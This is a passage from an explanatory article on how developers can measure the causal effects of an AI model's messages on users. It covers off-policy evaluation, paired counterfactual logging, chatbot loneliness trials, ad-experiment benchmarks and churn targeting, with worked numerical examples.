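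An earlier version of that study, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, used GPT-4 alone and reported a more serious problem for product teams. When the original researchers had found no effect, GPT-4 produced a statistically significant one 71.6% of the time. It reproduced 76% of the main effects they had found. Suppose a team has 100 ideas for rewording a message, and ten of them would make a difference. At those rates, the simulation would flag about eight of the ten and 64 of the other 90. Only about 11% of the flagged ideas would make a difference, hardly better than the 10% the team would get by choosing at random.

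Field experiments, which take place in ordinary life, are a harder test than surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers. Given a description of each experiment, the model had to choose between the real conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but journals tend to publish experiments that found something, so a forecaster who always ignored the "no relationship" option would probably do considerably better. The test covered only the direction of effects, and the researchers removed the sizes from conclusions that stated them.

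The method tended to repeat its errors. Over 20 attempts at each question, it was almost always right on about 71% of conclusions and almost always wrong on about 18%, so averaging repeated answers wouldn't help much. Chen and colleagues link the failures to ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. However, topic and tone together explained less than 8% of the variation in accuracy for every model they tested, so it is hard to tell in advance which forecasts will fail.

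A model may also have read the results it is supposed to forecast. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found that measured accuracy rose steadily with the amount of leaked answers in the training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which studied forecasts in general, found that accuracy was up to 0.26 higher on questions from before a model's training cutoff. Gemini models gave more extreme probabilities on those questions, but Anthropic's models did not, so a model that isn't overconfident may still have seen the answer.

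Researchers have checked for this in several ways. Hewitt and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies. Chen and colleagues compared papers by year and found the highest accuracy for those from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Their check is weaker because economists often circulate drafts for years before publication. But Lehr (2024) found that neither of two GPT models could predict new findings absent from its training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* recommends training one's own model, using one with open training data, or studying only settings verifiably newer than the training cutoff.

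*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) bases its forecasts on registrations and pre-analysis plans, which researchers write before they have a study's results. This avoids hints from the wording of a finished paper. The paper also checks forecasts that were suspiciously close to the true results, in case a plan had cited a similar result from a pilot study. It concludes that AI forecasts of treatment effects can already be useful, and suggests that fuller descriptions of studies could improve them.

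Training on experiments may help too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's. But this measures how well the model matches responses, and Li and Ji's climate study showed that a better match can come with worse estimates of effects.

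The strictest version of the parrot argument, in which a model can only repeat facts it has read, has difficulty explaining how models successfully forecast the results of unpublished studies. The forecasts are consistent with a looser version, in which a model learns patterns from many published experiments and applies them to similar new ones. Either way, language models seem to get some interventional knowledge from text.

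A next-message predictor may not use that knowledge, because forecasting an experiment and continuing a conversation are different tasks. A forecasting prompt describes a treatment that researchers assigned, while a next-message predictor is given only a conversation and is trained on logs to predict the replies that usually followed. A language model could correctly forecast that comforting messages would make users more likely to continue in a randomised test, but after enough training on the confounded comfort log, it would still predict that users are less likely to continue after comfort.

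## How can the effect of an assistant's message be measured?

Developers can measure the effect of a message without relying on a predictor. They can send different messages to comparable users and see what follows, or they can use the randomness already in an assistant's messages. In both cases they first have to choose which effect they want to measure, because a sound experiment on a chatbot can still measure a different one.

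### Which effect?

Fresh and Shin distinguish several effects that an experiment with a chatbot might be about. Here they are applied to an assistant for tenants.

| Effect of | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The group a user is in, with everything that comes with it | The new version or the old one |
| Policy | The rule that produces all the assistant's messages | Instructions to be civil throughout, or no such instructions |
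| Opening message | The first message only | A warm greeting or a brisk one |
| Message at a given history | One message, after the same conversation so far | The draft letter or the question about the lease |
| Feature | One property of a message or conversation | A civil or a curt tone |
| Dosage | How much of the feature builds up | One curt message or five |
| Whole conversation | Everything both sides write | One complete transcript or another |

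A company can randomly assign users to versions, so the effects near the top of the table are fairly easy to measure. A whole conversation can't be randomly assigned, because the user writes part of it.

In an example from Fresh and Shin, researchers want to know whether rude political conversations lower trust in democratic institutions, so they randomly assign people to a civil chatbot or a rude one. A therapist and an internet troll both get the rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll provokes it, so how rude each conversation becomes depends largely on the participant's own behaviour, even though the chatbot was assigned at random.

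Suppose 100 calm people and 100 combative people get the rude chatbot, and the conversation turns rude for 20 of the calm people and 80 of the combative ones. Whatever the chatbot writes, 60% of the calm people and 40% of the combative people trust institutions. Of the 100 people who had a rude conversation, 12 + 32 = 44 trust institutions. Of the 100 who had a civil one, 48 + 8 = 56 do. A researcher who sorted the transcripts by rudeness would find trust 12 points lower after rude conversations, although rudeness did not affect anyone's trust. Comparing everyone assigned to the rude chatbot with everyone assigned to the civil chatbot would correctly show no effect.

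Researchers can sometimes use the effect of being assigned a rude chatbot to calculate the effect of having a rude conversation. If the assignment raises the share of rude conversations from 10% to 50% and lowers average trust by four points, then dividing 4 by 0.4 gives a drop of ten points for the people whose conversations became rude because of the assignment. This calculation is correct only if the chatbot affects trust through rudeness alone and never makes anyone's conversation more civil. Fresh and Shin consider both assumptions demanding. For instance, a rude chatbot may also shorten conversations, and some people may respond to it by being kinder than usual.

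### Randomising users or single turns

The standard product test randomly assigns each user either the old assistant or the new one. It measures the effect of the policy, which is how much better or worse users would do on average if the company gave everyone the new assistant instead of the old one. The company doesn't need a model of its users or even their transcripts, but each assistant must follow the same rule for everyone assigned to it. If a chatbot learns which arguments work on people who distrust elections and then uses them on the next such person, later users get a different treatment from earlier ones.

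A test like this can't show which part of the policy made the difference. Instructions to be civil may also lead an assistant to write longer messages and sound more expert, and users may stay longer as a result.

The company can measure the effect of a single message by randomising which message the assistant sends at a point chosen in advance, such as the user's first complaint about a deposit. The system randomly sends either the draft letter or the question about the lease, and the conversation then continues normally. Suppose 2,000 users reach this point and half get each message. A month later, 600 of those who got the letter have their deposits back, compared with 550 of those who got the question. The estimated effect of sending the letter instead of the question is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 9. Halving the width of that interval would require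 four times as many users.

Measuring the average effect over all the deposit complaints doesn't require matching conversation histories, because the lottery makes the two groups alike in their histories and hidden traits. Measuring the effect after one exact history is harder, since Fresh and Shin worry that histories vary so much that few can be compared. To find out where the letter works best, they suggest grouping histories by a summary, such as how heated the conversation has become, and measuring the effect within each group.

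The average effect can change from one product to another even if the effects within groups do not. If the letter helps by ten points in calm conversations and hurts by five in heated ones, its average effect is +7 points where 80% of conversations are calm and −2 points where 20% are. The measured effect also includes the influence of everything the assistant writes after the randomised message, so a new version that follows up the letter differently could get a different result.

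### Tone comes with other features

Even randomising which message a user receives does not isolate the effect of tone, because a friendly message usually also differs from a curt one in length, detail and apparent expertise. Fresh and Shin call this feature bundling.

Suppose friendliness raises the share of users who continue by 2 percentage points, and a long message raises it by 8. Users are randomly assigned friendly or curt messages, but 90% of the friendly messages are long and only 40% of the curt ones are. The friendly messages will then do better by 2 + 8 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 6 points. The messages cause the whole difference, but only 2 points come from friendliness and the other 4 come from length.

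A developer can reduce the problem by writing pairs of messages with the same content and length. Varying several features independently also helps, but four features with two versions each produce 16 combinations, some of which make little sense. The conversation history also makes this harder, because the same words can have a different tone depending on what came before. "I understand your concern" may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after several dismissive replies.

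### Reusing a log by weighting it

Experiments take time, and every new idea needs another one. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how a new policy would do from conversations that the old one produced. Let π₀ be the logging policy and π the new policy. The basic estimate, which Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, apply to language models, is an average of the logged outcomes with a weight on each:

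estimated value of π = (1/n) Σ_i w_i Y_i, where w_i = π(A_i | H_i) / π₀(A_i | H_i)

The sum runs over the n logged cases. A message that the new policy would send twice as often as the logging policy gets a weight of 2, and a message that the new policy would never send gets a weight of 0. This method is called inverse propensity scoring because the weight's denominator is the message's "propensity", its probability under the logging policy.

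For example, in the version of the comforting message case where every distressed user mentioned crying, the chances of comfort are still 80% and 20%. The new policy would comfort everyone.

| User's remark | Message | Users | Continued | Weight | Continued × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crying | Comforting | 400 | 160 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 200 |
| Crying | Plain | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Comforting | 100 | 90 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 450 |
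| None | Plain | 400 | 320 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted total is 650 out of 1,000 users, or 65%, which is the true rate if everyone got comfort. The same calculation gives 55% for a policy of plain messages. The few users who got comfort without mentioning crying count five times each because they have to represent all the users who didn't mention it.

The estimate is unbiased if the log satisfies sequential ignorability and has overlap for every message that π would send, and if the probabilities in the weights are correct.

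If the log includes the probability the assistant actually used to choose each message, the analyst can make up for a missing confounder. Suppose nobody mentions crying and the assistant knows about the distress from a saved memory, which the log omits. An analyst who estimates the probabilities from the log will find that half of all users got comfort, give each comforted user a weight of 2, and get the misleading 50% again. But if the assistant recorded "0.8" or "0.2" next to each comforting message, the analyst can use the weights in the table and get 65% without knowing who was distressed.

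### Why long messages break the weights

The assistant in that example chose between two messages, but a real reply is a string of tokens. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the weight is also a product. If the new assistant multiplies the token probabilities in a 200-token reply by a geometric mean of 1.05, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If the mean for another 200-token reply is 0.95, the weight is about 0.00004. The first reply would count almost 500 million times as much as the second, although the two assistants differ by an average of only 5% per token.

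The estimate is still unbiased in theory, but in practice nearly every logged reply gets a weight close to zero, so the estimate is far too low until a reply with a very large weight appears and makes it far too high. Bhargava and colleagues note that the variance can be high whenever the two policies are not close.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this with five versions of an assistant on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. They treated GPT-5's scores as the true quality of each answer. To measure how much information was left after weighting, they used the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the comfort example it is 320, so the 1,000 logged conversations carry about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones. With full answers, the effective sample size could fall below 1% of the number of logged answers.

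Statistical methods for reducing extreme weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the resulting estimates picked the better of two versions only 47% of the time, which is about chance. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to poor coverage. For each new version, they defined a region of typical answers that would contain 90% of its own output. When the new version differed meaningfully from the old assistant, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell in that region, and adjusting the weights cannot add the missing answers. The token probabilities they obtained were also unreliable, so even for a copy of the logging model, where every weight should be 1, the effective sample size before any correction was 26%.

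Having each version write fresh answers and scoring them with a cheap judge model did work, after the judge was corrected against a small number of GPT-5 scores. This method ranked 94% of pairs correctly on average. It suits questions about the quality of an answer, since generating text costs little. It is less useful for measuring effects on users, because nobody has received the fresh answers, so there are no user reactions to score unless they are simulated.

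### Choosing tools, or comparing meanings

Landesberg and Narayan suggest that off-policy evaluation may still work for short outputs, nearly identical policies and choices such as which tool to use. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied it to choices of this kind, made by a coach that answered questions about people's data from wearable devices. They weighted two choices the coach made at each turn, rather than its exact words: which tool to use (web search, code, email or none) and whether to write a concise or a detailed answer. These choices have only eight combinations, which keeps the weights manageable.

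Seven students used the coach and rated 280 of its 350 turns. Ozolcer and Bae then estimated how four policies for using tools would have performed. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But always using tools lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, and raised it by about half a standard deviation for people with high literacy and low confidence.

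The seven people were split into four groups, an average of fewer than two per group, so the harm to a "group" might reflect one student having a bad week. The 95% interval for always using tools runs from 0.001 to 0.524 and overlaps with those of the other policies. The ranking also depends on how the score is calculated. Always using tools came out slightly worse than never using them when the score was user satisfaction alone, and also when it was an unweighted score for tool results and engagement. The system had not logged its probabilities, so Ozolcer and Bae had to reconstruct them, and nobody ran the four policies on new users to check the estimates.

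The study also evaluated each turn separately. Evaluating a whole conversation would require multiplying the weights for all its turns, which brings back the problem of long texts on a smaller scale. If a new policy were twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten logged choices, that conversation would get a weight of 1,024.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, keep the full text but replace its probability with its meaning. Their method assumes that people have rated the answers of an old model and not those of a new one. Several small language models rate all the answers. An embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method then chooses weights for the old answers that bring the weighted collection as close as possible to the new answers, measured by the total distance one would have to move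 one collection to turn it into the other. This measure comes from a field of mathematics called optimal transport. The estimate is

average small-model rating of the new answers + Σ_i w_i × (human rating_i − small-model rating_i)

where the sum runs over the old answers and the weights add up to 1. If the small models predict a 70% win rate for the new model but overrate similar old answers by six points, the estimate is 64%. The structure comes from an older "doubly robust" method, which uses ordinary probability weights in the second term. Bhargava and colleagues explain that such an estimate is unbiased if either the model of the ratings or the weights are right. A next-message predictor could serve as the model in such an estimate, with logged replies correcting its errors.

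| Average error in estimated win rate, in points | GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, corrected without weights | 8.6 | 13.9 |
| Small models, corrected with estimated probability ratios | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 15.3 | 15.9 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in both cases, though its results for Claude varied widely over ten runs (standard deviation 7.7 points). The method needs the new answers to be similar in meaning to old ones, and the small models' errors to change gradually as meaning changes. A gentle refusal and a blunt one mean much the same thing, so the method could treat them as similar even if users react to them quite differently. Xiang and colleagues have applied it only to single exchanges, and it can require a lot of computation. It also assumes that the rating depends only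 on the prompt and the answer, so it doesn't correct for hidden differences between the users who got different answers.

### Keeping one answer back

A chatbot that samples its words could have sent the same user a different answer, so chance has already run a tiny experiment in every exchange. Ordinary logs waste it because they don't record what else the assistant might have written. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose recording it, which they call logging counterfactual exposures. For an assistant that sometimes writes comforting answers and sometimes plain ones, the method goes like this:

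1. The assistant generates two answers from the same input. The user gets one, and the log keeps both.
2. The log also records how likely the unshown answer was to be shown, relative to the shown one.
3. A classifier marks each answer as comforting or plain.
4. The analyst drops every pair in which both answers are of the same kind.
5. In the remaining pairs, the analyst compares users who were shown the comforting answer with users who were shown the plain one, using weights if the two answers were not equally likely to be shown.

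When they were equally likely, the estimate is

E[Y | comforting shown, plain kept back] − E[Y | plain shown, comforting kept back]

In the original comfort example, the log contains no trace of users' distress. If the assistant draws two answers independently, the chance of getting one of each kind is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% in both groups, or 160 of the 500 users in each group.

| Users with one answer of each kind | Shown comforting | Of these, continued | Shown plain | Of these, continued |
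|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 80 | 32 | 80 | 24 |
| Not distressed | 80 | 72 | 80 | 64 |
| Total, as the analyst sees it | 160 | 104 (65%) | 160 | 88 (55%) |

The difference is now +10 points, which is the true effect, whereas the difference in the ordinary log was −20. The only change is the second answer the log now holds for each user.

Hidden confounders cause no bias here because both answers in a pair were written for the same person. The user's distress affects which two answers become candidates, but once the pair has one answer of each kind, the user gets one of them at random. Athey and colleagues prove that the comparison is then valid even if nobody observes the confounder.

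It is essential to drop matched pairs, where both answers are comforting or both are plain. A user with two comforting answers is probably distressed and a user with two plain ones probably isn't, so comparing them would bring the confounding back. Counting matched pairs as zeros in the average would instead shrink the effect. In the table's example, 68% of pairs match, so the effect would fall from ten points to 3.2.

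The relative probability in step 2 matters for systems that select two candidates and then favour one of them, as a recommender might. Athey and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers compute it from the token probabilities that some providers return. But this isn't necessary for two independent draws from the same model. The probability of drawing answer a and then answer b is π₀(a | H) × π₀(b | H), the same as that of drawing b and then a, so each answer was equally likely to be the one shown. Weighting these pairs by their token probabilities would distort the result.

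In another version, the analyst runs the assistant many more times on the saved input and counts how often it writes a comforting answer for this user. The analyst then weights by the probability of that kind of answer, which might be 0.8, instead of the tiny probability of the exact text. Athey and colleagues recommend repeating the run until the kind of answer the user got has come up r times. If that takes T runs, T/r equals 1/P on average, where P is the probability of that kind of answer. With r = 5 and a kind of answer that comes up a quarter of the time, it takes about 20 runs. They suggest using an r between five and ten and leaving out users for whom the assistant nearly always writes the same kind of answer.

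The method is still subject to feature bundling. It measures the effect of showing the more comforting of two answers that this assistant might have written, including the effect of whatever tends to accompany comfort in its writing, such as greater length. Athey and colleagues argue that a company needs to know this combined effect if it is considering steering its assistant towards comforting answers. A psychologist interested in comfort itself could use only pairs whose two answers are equally long, but there won't be any if comforting answers are always longer. The result also depends mostly on users whom the assistant is about as likely to comfort as not. A user it comforts 99% of the time has only a 2% chance of getting a pair in which one answer is comforting and the other isn't.

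Generating a second answer doubles the cost of generating text, but the company can do it later, in bulk and for only a sample of conversations. Late reruns must use the same model version, instructions, memories and settings as the original. Athey and colleagues propose checking this by comparing the reruns with the answers users saw. Among users whose reruns are comforting 30% of the time, about 30% should have been shown a comforting answer.

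They have not yet reported results from a live chatbot. Their evidence comes from proofs and an invented example in which a language model writes pitches for loans, a recommender picks two for each lender, and a coin toss decides which one the lender gets. As the recommender relied more on a hidden trait of the lenders, the estimate from a regression that adjusted for their recorded traits moved further from the true effect, while the estimate from the paired comparison still matched it. This follows from the proofs because the coin toss is built into the example. A real test would also have to deal with a classifier that mislabels answers and software that doesn't reproduce its first run exactly.

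### What an average effect leaves out

All of these methods estimate averages, in which opposite effects on different people can cancel out. In the earlier hidden-coin example, switching messages changed every user's answer, but the average effect was zero. Breaking the results down by recorded traits helps, as Ozolcer and Bae's groups illustrate, but it requires far more data. With ten equal groups, each group's confidence interval is about three times as wide as the overall one.

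Experiments also tend to measure quick outcomes, such as a rating or another message. A tenant may thank the assistant for a letter that the landlord then ignores. Landesberg and Narayan had a similar problem with their cheap judge. Their correction, fitted on the original assistant, worked for three other versions but heavily overrated a deliberately unhelpful one. They found this by checking a sample of that version's answers against the expensive scores. A company could check its quick measures the same way by asking a random sample of users, a month later, whether they got their money back, and repeating the check whenever the assistant changes.

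Neither weighting nor a second draw can measure the effect of a message that the assistant never writes. Suppose the current version never suggests mediation to tenants who complain about a deposit, and a new version would suggest it to 30% of them. Existing data can help predict how many of the other 70% would recover their money. Among the 30%, anywhere from none to all could recover it, so the estimate for the whole group has a range of 30 percentage points until the company suggests mediation to some real tenants.

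## How far do estimates from logs miss, and does the error change decisions?

Some research teams have studied the same kind of response both by observing what people chose to do and by assigning it at random. Their results give an idea of how large the errors are in real cases and when an error would lead a company to the wrong choice.

### ChatGPT in the logs and in a trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the first, automatic classifiers searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support, and 4,076 users answered a short survey. The second was a 28-day trial. The researchers gave 2,539 recruits ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 finished.

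The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT (text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a neutral one) and one of three instructions (discuss a set personal topic, discuss a set practical topic such as budgeting, or talk about anything). Participants chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Result |
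|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes, but the analysis adjusts for hours of use | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with voice |
| Personal or open-ended conversations | Yes, with the same adjustment | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use, with personal topics |
| More or less time with ChatGPT | No | Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less |
| End of the month or start | No, and every group used ChatGPT | People were less lonely and socialised less at the end |

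The finding about heavy use is observational, even though it comes from a trial. Phang and colleagues found that people's emotional state at the start could strongly influence both how much they used ChatGPT and how they felt at the end, which makes it a confounder. They measured that state, so an analyst can adjust for it. But a breakup in the second week could also make someone lonelier and lead them to use ChatGPT more often, and the starting questionnaire would not capture the breakup.

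Adjusting for hours of use also weakens the randomised comparisons, because the assigned version may have affected the hours. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. If the engaging voice held the attention of people who would have stopped early with text, those who used text for 20 minutes a day might have been lonelier from the start than those who used the voice for just as long. Comparing people with equal hours would then make the voice look better than it is. About 61% of the recruits also did not finish, and random assignment protects the comparison only if similar people left each group.

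The trial still provides a check on two patterns in the logs. In a sample of 398,707 conversations from ordinary ChatGPT users, most of the classifiers found emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned voice or text at random, ChatGPT's messages contained such cues more often in text than with either voice. A developer who had only the logs might have expected that moving people from text to voice would make conversations far more emotional. The logs may show the opposite pattern because people with something personal to discuss prefer to speak. Part of the reversal could have other causes, since the trial's voices had special instructions and participants with a voice version could also type.

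The other pattern is that, outside the trial, people who thought of ChatGPT as a friend tended to get more pet names and talk of relationships from it. A predictor trained on such logs would probably learn that affectionate messages from ChatGPT come before affectionate replies from users. In the trial, the engaging voice produced more emotional cues than the neutral one, but users' messages did not differ in the same way. Much of the link in the logs may therefore come from users being affectionate first and ChatGPT responding in kind.

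### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Surveys generally find that people who use chatbots for company are worse off. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed survey answers from 1,131 users of Character.AI and 4,363 chat sessions that 244 of them donated. Using the chatbots for companionship was consistently associated with lower well-being. But people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbots, and having few friends can itself lower well-being. Stanford (2026) nevertheless described the survey in causal terms, reporting that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse".

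Following people over time rules out only some of the other explanations for a link between chatbot use and loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. An increase in chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not predict changes on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Later loneliness can't have caused earlier chatbot use, but something else, such as losing a job, could have caused both.

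A model can also predict loneliness well without showing how chatbots affect it. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. The model relied on factors such as neuroticism and social network size, and the amount of chatbot use did not directly predict loneliness.

The effect in the largest trial was in the same direction as in the surveys. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked randomly chosen French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The conversation group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed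 than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

Despite this agreement, the surveys could still overstate the size of the effect several times over while getting its sign right. A survey association combines any effect of chatbots on loneliness with the tendency of lonely people to seek out chatbots, and both would make users look lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, planned to measure the association between AI use and loneliness in the same sample before the experiment began. This kind of design can show how much of the association is causal.

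Smaller trials are harder to interpret. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest effect that a simple comparison will detect 80% of the time is about

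2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The formula gives 0.06 for the 4,000 people per group in the French plan and 0.41 for the Replika trial's groups of about 91, so the Replika trial could easily have missed a harmful effect of the size the French trial was designed to detect. Adjusting for people's starting scores would make both trials more sensitive, but not enough to remove the difference. A trial as large as the French one can also detect effects too small for most people to notice, which is a reason for caution about its result.

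A chatbot's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which 296 new university students either texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the student pairs had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions, so the trial may have put the chatbot at some disadvantage.

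Other experiments found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) began with user reviews suggesting that companion apps relieve loneliness, and its experiments supported this. But the relief in such experiments is temporary, over periods of up to about a week. One of the researchers behind the student trial told 404 Media that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot, and compared this to eating candy.

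The French participants also rated their conversations as pleasant, even as their loneliness rose. Training an assistant on immediate reactions could favour messages that make the user's month worse, even with an unbiased estimate of how each message affects the user's next reply, because the reply R and the later outcome Y can move in opposite directions.

### What 5,000 facts about each user could not fix

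The chatbot surveys and trials mostly studied different people and uses, so the gap between their results doesn't cleanly measure bias. Advertising research gives a better measure because researchers can estimate the same campaign's effect with and without using random assignment. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon and Moakler (2022) did this for 663 large experiments at Facebook.

Facebook selects which ads people see, so an analyst without an experiment has to deal with confounding. Gordon and Moakler could adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user, more than most advertisers can obtain.

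They tried two methods. Stratified propensity score matching estimates each user's chance of seeing the ad, then compares users who saw it with users who had a similar chance but didn't. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who responds, then checks whether the two models' errors are related. The table gives the median "lift", which is the percentage by which the ad increased responses.

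| Response | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 24% | 64% |

The methods' median estimates differed by a factor of two to three, even though they used the same campaigns and the same facts about users. For early responses, the medians were 90 percentage points apart, so at least one must be off by 45 points or more. Gordon and Moakler found significant errors compared with the experiments and concluded that they could not reliably estimate a campaign's effect, even with such rich data.

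The error may be smaller in some conversation logs. Ad platforms choose who sees an ad through complex processes that keep changing, and even 5,000 facts about a user may not include what influenced the choice. A chatbot with no memory or files bases its message only on the conversation, which a complete log contains. Lift can also make an error look larger than it is in practice. If two people in 1,000 would buy without the ad, lifts of 24% and 64% mean about 0.5 and 1.3 extra buyers per 1,000.

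Other differences make effects harder to estimate in conversations. A campaign shows the same few ads to many people, but a chatbot rarely writes the same message twice, and its memories may be missing from the log. The Facebook results are still good evidence that having many user features does not guarantee a correct estimate, but they don't measure the error in chat logs.

### When the right order is enough

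Fernández-Loría and Provost argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) that errors in the size of an effect may not matter to a company that only has to pick the better message. The company needs to rank its options correctly for each person, and it can do that even if it is wrong about the size of every effect.

A biased estimate can lead to better choices than an unbiased one. Suppose that 60% of tenants would recover their deposits if the assistant sent the draft letter, and 55% if it asked about the lease. An experiment with 100 tenants per message would give unbiased estimates, but the question would come out ahead by chance about 24% of the time. Estimates from a log of a million conversations might be too high by two points for the letter and five for the question. The letter's estimated advantage would then be two points instead of five,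 but the letter would come out ahead practically every time.

As with the errors of simulated users, only the difference between the two biases affects the comparison.

Suppose the log records outcomes only for tenants who come back to the assistant, and successful tenants come back more often. This adds ten points to both messages' recorded success rates, so the letter remains ahead. Now suppose the assistant was also more likely to ask about the lease when a saved memory showed the tenant kept careful records. Such tenants recover more deposits whichever message they get. This selection raises the question's recorded rate by a further four points and lowers the letter's by eight.

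| | True success rate | Log with equal bias | Log with unequal bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letter | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Question about the lease | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Letter's advantage | +5 points | +5 points | −7 points |

A company that relied on the second log would switch to the question, and 50 fewer tenants in every 1,000 would get their money back. The loss from a wrong choice is always smaller than the difference between the biases, which is 12 points here, because if the better message's true advantage were larger than that, it would still have come out ahead in the log.

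When an assistant chooses between only two messages, confounding tends to bias the two estimates unequally. Careful tenants who got the question are missing from the group that got the letter, so their absence lowers one group's average while their presence raises the other's. In the distressed-user example, the log's estimate of continuation was 15 points too low after comfort and 15 points too high after the plain message, which was enough to reverse the ranking. The ranking is more likely to be right when the logged assistant sent both messages to similar people. For example, two differently worded comforting messages might both look worse than they are, by similar amounts.

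*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) calls effect estimation a "safeguard", because decision-making methods rely on causal assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders, that their users do not always state. It adds that estimating effects helps to filter out options that don't work. An analyst can't tell from a ranking whether the assumptions behind it hold, and the two logs in the table would look equally trustworthy. Fernández-Loría and Provost themselves say that companies should not stop investing in randomised experiments.

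### The customers most likely to leave

A ranking can also be accurate but order people by the wrong quantity. Companies commonly predict which customers are about to leave and send offers to those at greatest risk. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) questioned this practice using field data, including data from a wireless company. Ascarza compared customers' risk of leaving with the chance that contact would keep them (American Marketing Association [AMA], 2019). The customers most likely to leave were not the ones contact helped most, so it is better to target those who will respond to it.

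An invented example shows how much this can matter.

| Customers | Leave without contact | Leave with contact | Customers kept per 1,000 contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60% | 58% | 20 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 20% | 100 |
| Low risk | 5% | 8% | −30 |

A perfect forecast of which customers will leave ranks the high-risk group first, but contacting the medium-risk group would keep five times as many customers, because most high-risk customers have already decided to leave.

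The negative number for the low-risk group has some basis in real campaigns. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, reports a field experiment in which a mobile-phone company contacted some customers to recommend a different plan. In MediaPost's *Customer Retention Efforts Can Backfire*, Ascarza explains that many customers stay because of inertia, which calls from the company can disrupt. A Knowledge at Wharton interview with Iyengar includes the advice not to remind customers that they have options.

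Later work trains models to rank customers by the effect of contacting them. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* uses a loss function based on the profit from contacting each customer, after the cost of contact. In two field experiments, the resulting campaigns were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models.

A developer could make the same mistake with a next-message predictor. Suppose it correctly identifies the users who are about to give up on the deposit problem, and the assistant sends them an encouraging message. Some of them may be leaving because they have hired a lawyer, and encouragement won't change that. Users outside this group, who seem less likely to leave, might stay if the assistant asked one useful question. To find them, the developer needs to know how each group responds to the question, which a forecast of who will leave doesn't show.

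### Which decisions can tolerate the error?

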